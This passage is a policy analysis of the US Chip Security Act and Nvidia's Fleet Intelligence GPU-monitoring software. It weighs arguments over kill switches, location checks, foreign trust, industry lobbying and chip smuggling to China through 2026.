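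A condition of sale binds only the company that accepts it. In the smuggling route that Grunewald described, a shell company would sign the agreement, resell the chips and disappear, and the final user would not have agreed to the condition. The condition would still be useful, because if the chips stopped responding, Nvidia could identify the customer that had promised to keep them online. Nvidia would then have to investigate, refuse further sales or inform BIS.

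The same reasoning would allow a kill switch if the seller disclosed it. Reber's example of a car dealer who can apply the parking brake is closer to ordinary business than he suggests. Some American lenders install devices that stop a car from starting if the borrower misses payments. Many people dislike the practice, but borrowers agree to it in the loan contract. The consent argument therefore works against kill switches that buyers don't know about or can't realistically refuse. Reber needs the security argument to oppose one that a buyer has knowingly accepted. For location checks, the consent argument supports disclosure and a real choice before purchase, but it doesn't require that the owner be free to switch the check off afterwards.

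Reber also argues that the law requires companies to fix vulnerabilities, not create them, and says that until recently nobody questioned this. He cites no statute, and the 1994 wiretap law is a counterexample because it requires companies to build in access for the government. Even a general duty to fix vulnerabilities would not show that a location check is a vulnerability, and Congress could make an exception. The principle is still a sensible test for new mandates. The June 2026 text adopts part of it by requiring the Secretary to study whether enhanced mechanisms would introduce new vulnerabilities, and to prioritize reducing cybersecurity risks when developing the requirements.

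### Trust

Reber's last argument is that foreign customers will buy elsewhere if they suspect hidden controls in American chips, which would harm the US economy and national security. He gives little support for this claim. CSIS makes the case in more detail and extends it to location checks, using three precedents.

The first is the F-35 fighter jet. Spain, Portugal and Switzerland have backed away from purchases or reconsidered them, partly because they worry about American control through the aircraft's software. CSIS also mentions rising costs and a wish for strategic autonomy. The case resembles a kill switch much more than a location check, since a government that buys a fighter cares above all whether it will fly in a crisis.

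CSIS also cites Clipper, saying that European and Asian firms used privacy to sell rival products and that American companies lost business. Clipper is a reasonable precedent for a control that exposes customers' data, but a ping does not expose it. CSIS's third example, the H20, shows that Beijing can turn even a proposal for tracking against an American company. But Nvidia's denial did not end the Chinese criticism, and dropping the Chip Security Act might not end it either. CSIS gives no figures for past or future sales lost because of location checks.

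Supporters of the bill expect the opposite effect. The Foundation for American Innovation argues that the United States could spread its AI technology more aggressively if it knew that chips were reaching their intended buyers. In *Why America Needs the Chip Security Act*, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund argues that checks would let BIS approve larger shipments to buyers it trusts. Otherwise, it says, BIS must either restrict exports broadly, which pushes other countries towards Chinese chips, or approve more exports and let more chips reach smugglers.

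This would work only if BIS relaxed its rules once the checks were in place, and the bill does not require it to. The July 2025 draft said that the mechanisms might allow "streamlined and larger shipments", but only in a non-binding statement of Congress's views. Under the June 2026 text, the Secretary would report any recommendations for more flexible export rules. A foreign buyer would therefore have to accept the checks without knowing whether the rules would be relaxed.

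How many customers could leave also depends on what else they can buy. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund says Huawei can make only 200,000 AI chips a year, while one estimate put annual Chinese demand for the H20 alone at 1.8 million. On those figures, Huawei could meet about a ninth of that demand even if it exported nothing. The risk to American sales is therefore mainly long-term, as other governments invest in suppliers they trust more. The June 2026 text allows for this by requiring the Secretary to assess foreign competition every year and permitting the Secretary, under certain conditions, to waive requirements that burden American firms too heavily.

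Monitoring that can reveal a GPU's location evidently does not drive every customer away. By 1 December 2026 Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software covered more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs and used signal delays, among other data, to assess their location, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). But Nvidia had only just made the software compulsory for some customers, so the figure is weak evidence about those who would object. A customer might also trust Nvidia with this information but not a government that can demand it.

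The trust argument is persuasive against kill switches, even without sales figures. A foreign bank or ministry that bought a chip Washington could disable would be taking a risk it could not manage, and any rival chipmaker without such a switch would have a selling point. The evidence is inconclusive on whether the argument also holds against location checks. Much would depend on who saw the data and whether buyers got easier access to chips in return.

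Reber's remedy for distrust includes "independent validation" of a product's security, but he cites no outside examination to support his statement that Nvidia's chips contain no hidden controls, so a buyer who already suspects the company has only its word.

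## What Nvidia and the chip industry did after the post

Reber's post did not address location checks, but Nvidia's trade association had already opposed them. In July 2025 the Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA), which also represents AMD and other leading chip companies, joined TechNet and other industry bodies in a letter to the House Foreign Affairs Committee. According to Transformer, they called the tracking requirements in the Chip Security Act "burdensome" and warned that the bill might cost too much and still fail. They wanted a "comprehensive technical feasibility and standardization review process" before Congress legislated.

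In their letter, the trade associations asked for the technology to be "validated at a global deployment scale" before the Act took effect. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund replied that this was a Catch-22, since nobody can validate the technology at that scale without deploying it. The complaint is fair, although a trial on a few thousand GPUs would have avoided the problem. In September, the Information Technology Industry Council (ITI, 2025) asked Congress to back the White House's proposed study of location verification instead of the bill as it then stood. It also warned that Chinese chipmakers could market their products as "tracking-free".

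### Fleet Intelligence as an optional tool

In December 2025 Nvidia announced monitoring software for data-centre GPUs, which it later named Fleet Intelligence. The announcement, *Opt-In NVIDIA Software Enables Data Center Fleet Management*, describes a small program that customers install on their own servers. The program sends readings on power use, temperature, configuration and errors to a cloud service, and customers see the results on a dashboard. Nvidia presented the software as a maintenance tool and did not mention exports or smuggling.

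Nvidia explicitly ruled out remote control, saying that the data flow one way and that the software "cannot modify GPU configurations or underlying operations". It added that its GPUs "do not have hardware tracking technology, kill switches and backdoors". Reber had not mentioned tracking in August, so this denial went further than his. It is still compatible with a location service, because a signing key in the chip is not a tracker by itself and needs software and outside servers to determine the chip's location.

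Nvidia confirmed to Reuters at the time that the tool could show which country a chip was in, but would not say whether it could help prevent smuggling, according to Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review. TechSpot pointed out that the opt-in design would limit what the tool could achieve.

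Nvidia made Fleet Intelligence generally available in May 2026, for free, and published the agent's source code so that customers could see what it collects. The release includes attestation, which checks that a GPU is genuine and that nobody has tampered with its configuration. The agent collects measurements signed inside the GPU, and an Nvidia service compares them with the expected values, daily or on demand.

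Nvidia said the software would monitor three generations of GPU (Hopper, Blackwell and Vera Rubin) but offered attestation only on the last two. Hopper includes the H100, the chip that vendors in Shenzhen were selling openly. For an H100, the service therefore has to rely on what the customer's server reports, and a dishonest customer could in principle alter the agent to keep reporting a GPU that had been removed. A location check based on attestation has already worked on H100s, so the lack of attestation for Hopper seems to come from how Nvidia built the product, not from the chip.

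### The Chip Security Act in 2026

Three months after Nvidia announced Fleet Intelligence, the Semiconductor Industry Association's *SIA Statement on Chip Security Act* (2026) rejected "blanket mandates for new, untested, and potentially infeasible on-chip mechanisms". This does not directly contradict Nvidia's announcement, since Fleet Intelligence runs on the server and not on the chip. But the statement describes the bill poorly, because the bill did not require on-chip mechanisms.

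DQ India published a more careful objection shortly before the House Foreign Affairs Committee took up the bill. *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act* accepts that companies may have valid commercial reasons to verify locations. It objects only to a government mandate, because it would make American technology look as if Washington controlled it. A chipmaker could hold this view and still run its own tracking programme.

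The committee approved the bill on 26 March by 42 votes to 0. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) compares the committee's version with the original and shows that it gave industry more time. The Commerce Department would have a year, instead of 180 days, to require basic mechanisms, and two years, instead of one, to assess enhanced mechanisms. It could then choose whether to require the enhanced mechanisms, and would have up to two more years to do so. The original obliged it to require any that it found appropriate. Rehman also objects that the audits are only "periodic". Announced inspections give a company time to hide chips or move them back into place.

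Rehman assumes that the SIA's lobbying lengthened the deadlines but offers no evidence. Huizenga's remark about "industry feedback" is too vague to show whether the lobbying had that effect.

The committee's text ordered the department to issue a rule under which BIS would be told of every failed check. Under Huizenga's amendment of 28 June (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), the rule "may include" such a requirement but does not have to. This later change may matter more than the deadlines, because without the requirement a smuggler could switch the check off and BIS might never find out.

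On 18 June, six companies that specialise in tracking sensitive technology wrote to congressional leaders in support of the bill. NBC News' *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support* names three of them: GeoComply, Multibeam and Fortaegis. GeoComply already checks whether Amazon Prime Video and BBC customers are in a permitted place. The six called the requirements "technically feasible" and predicted faster export approvals and larger sales. NBC News notes that they would probably profit from a mandate, so their confidence deserves as much scepticism as the chipmakers' doubts.

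In July lawmakers moved to put the bill and two other export-control measures into the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Chow (2026) reports in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* that Beijing objected that the measures threatened global supply chains. By late September Nvidia and AMD were lobbying the Trump administration to remove or soften the defence bill's chip provisions, Mills (2026) reports in *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD*. Mills names the AI Overwatch Act, which restricts sales of the most powerful chips to China, as one of the targets.

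### What Foster says Nvidia told him

On 12 November 2026 MIT Technology Review published an interview with Foster. He said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that the company could meet the bill's location requirements. "They never put anything in writing," he said, but when technical safeguards came up, their reaction was "yeah, of course we can do this". Nvidia did not reply when the magazine asked it to comment or confirm his account.

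The only source for this is Foster, who co-sponsors the bill and wants a stricter one. He named no one at Nvidia, and he said he had not asked why the company was not adopting such tools voluntarily. His account is still plausible. Nvidia had already told Reuters that its software could show which country a chip was in, and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund quotes the company as calling software-based location verification "technically feasible to develop". If that quotation is accurate, Nvidia had conceded nearly as much in public as Foster says it did in private, although MIT Technology Review described the private remark as going further.

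Foster's account is more awkward for the SIA. If he is right, Nvidia's trade association was calling the requirements "potentially infeasible" while Nvidia's own staff thought them feasible. The SIA might answer that it represents many companies, some of whose chips may be harder to check. It might also say that a method can work on one company's chips and still fail to catch smugglers. Foster's anecdote doesn't address that last, harder point.

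### Fleet Intelligence becomes a requirement

By then Nvidia had begun to use the software for more than maintenance. On 6 November Tom's Hardware, citing Bloomberg, reported that cloud companies in Southeast Asia now had to register with Fleet Intelligence to become official Nvidia partners. A month earlier, MIT Technology Review had asked Nvidia whether the tool could prevent smuggling. Nvidia avoided the question, replying that governments and the media had found "insignificant diversion" of controlled products, "a drop in the bucket" compared with the computing power China already had.

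On 30 November, Nvidia extended the requirement to all neoclouds outside the United States. It described the software as a tool that lets customers "verify the identity and location of their products for BIS audits", and said its staff would also keep visiting customers' sites to check that products were still there. Nvidia also created a chief compliance officer role and said its chief security officer, the position Reber held when he wrote the post, would report directly to Huang.

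The wording suggests that customers will collect the evidence and show it to BIS during an audit. Nvidia did not announce a live feed to the government. It also did not say what it would do about a neocloud that refused to install the software or whose GPUs stopped reporting.

The requirement keeps most of the standards in Reber's post. Fleet Intelligence is software, so Nvidia can patch it. Nvidia has disclosed it and published the agent's code. The agent only reads data, so nobody can use it to switch off a GPU. But Nvidia has dropped the standard of customer choice, although its December announcement had "Opt-In" in the title. Customers probably also have less control over the data. In December Nvidia called the data "customer managed and customizable", but a company that has to prove to an auditor where its GPUs are can hardly leave out their location.

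The requirement also misses much of the smuggling trade because it does not cover the distributors and shell companies that smugglers usually use. About 100,000 GPUs are on Fleet Intelligence, a small share of the millions Nvidia has sold. That still weakens the trade associations' complaint that nobody has tried such software at scale, though most of those GPUs presumably belong to customers who volunteered and had no reason to cheat.

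Martin got an early reaction from Richard Rudometkin, a vice president at International Computer Concepts, an Illinois-based Nvidia partner that sells Nvidia systems and has a hub in Malaysia. He worried about "another hurdle" for honest customers who had already passed background checks. His main concern was the rules BIS had issued earlier in November, which require a licence to export advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil. If promising to use Fleet Intelligence would help his customers get approval, he said, "we're going to do it".

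That is close to what CNAS and RAND proposed in 2024, which was that buyers accept verification in return for easier access to chips. So far only the verification is in place, because BIS has not said it will treat users of Fleet Intelligence more generously. Rudometkin is also a seller with orders to fill, and a foreign ministry might take a different view.

### Huang's testimony and the defence bill

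Three days after the announcement, Huang testified before the Senate Banking Committee, where senators questioned him about export controls and sales to Megaspeed, a Singaporean company that US authorities are investigating over GPU smuggling to China. Megaspeed says the reports about its business lack verifiable evidence. According to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026), Huang acknowledged that smugglers are getting computers with Nvidia chips into China.

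In May 2025 Huang had said there was no evidence of diversion. His admission does not contradict Nvidia's later claim that diversion was insignificant, because that claim was about scale. But the claim was already hard to defend, because in March 2026 the Justice Department had charged three people with conspiring to send $2.5 billion worth of AI chips to China. That is about a seventh of Nvidia's revenue from China in the financial year to January 2025.

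According to *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026), Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, accused Huang of having "repeatedly lied" to justify his chip sales to China. Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, said that Nvidia had spent $5 million lobbying against an earlier bill of his and now claimed to support it. That dispute was about which chips Nvidia may sell to China, not about tracking them. In its 30 November announcement, Nvidia had offered to work with Congress against smuggling, but it did not endorse the Chip Security Act.

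Shortly before the hearing, Tim Scott, the committee's chairman, agreed to attach three bills to the defence bill. Faisal reports that House and Senate leaders had already agreed, and that Scott was the last lawmaker whose consent the sponsors needed. The AI Overwatch Act would bar sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, and the MATCH Act would restrict sales and servicing of chipmaking machines. The Chip Security Act would direct the Commerce Department to require "location tracking or inventory monitoring" for advanced chips shipped abroad.

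As of 4 December 2026, the Act was close to passing, but Congress had not yet published the final text of the defence bill. The phrase "or inventory monitoring" suggests that exporters could still comply without pings. If the Act passes, Nvidia could offer Fleet Intelligence as a ready-made way to comply, while competitors without such a tool may have to build one or pay for audits.

### Researchers and chipmakers

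The researchers who proposed location checks seem to have worked mostly outside the chip industry. Nvidia did not respond when Transformer asked about their ideas in 2025, and none of the researchers quoted in Transformer's article describes working with a chipmaker. The closest thing to a consultation on record is the series of conversations held by Foster, a legislator.

The researchers therefore relied on what Nvidia had already published or sold. Critics had said that the 180-day deadline was too short because major changes to a chip's architecture take two to three years. Petrie, the researcher who proposed embedded off-switches, cited Nvidia's own documentation in reply and said the necessary key was already in the processors. The demonstration on H100s supported him, since it required neither a new chip nor a new network of servers. It showed that the method works when the chip's owner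 cooperates, but did not test it against an owner who wants to cheat.

IAPS also estimated that the necessary firmware update might cost less than $1 million to roll out, and that the whole system could be ready in as little as six months. It put the first-year cost, including the landmark servers, at no more than about $13.5 million, or roughly 0.01% of Nvidia's revenue in the financial year to January 2025. This leaves out the cost to customers, the staff BIS would need to follow up failed checks, and any lost sales, which chipmakers say they fear most.

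Nvidia's timetable loosely fits the estimate. The company made its monitoring software generally available about five months after announcing it, though it had started work before the announcement and did not have to build a worldwide network of landmarks.

Political pressure, not feasibility, probably explains why Nvidia waited until November 2026 to require the software. The tool had been on general release since May, and Nvidia announced no technical advance with the requirement. The mood in Washington, however, had changed. On 24 November Talking Points Memo's *Why Republicans Joining Dems in Pledges to Go After Chip Export Controls* described a growing "bipartisan eruption of anti-Nvidia sentiment" in Congress. Nvidia announced the requirement six days later, in the same week as Huang's hearing and during the last negotiations over the defence bill. Foster had predicted "a lot of political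 pressure" on companies to verify where their chips are.

The timing is only circumstantial evidence, and Nvidia has not explained its decision. The partner rule in Southeast Asia also shows that the company was acting before the November pressure peaked, although Washington was already frustrated by smuggling through the region. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace had told Transformer in 2025 that location verification made sense only while the US government cared about restricting China's access to chips, and that this concern "may not exist for much longer". The administration was loosening controls at that time, and Nvidia could leave the researchers unanswered with little risk.
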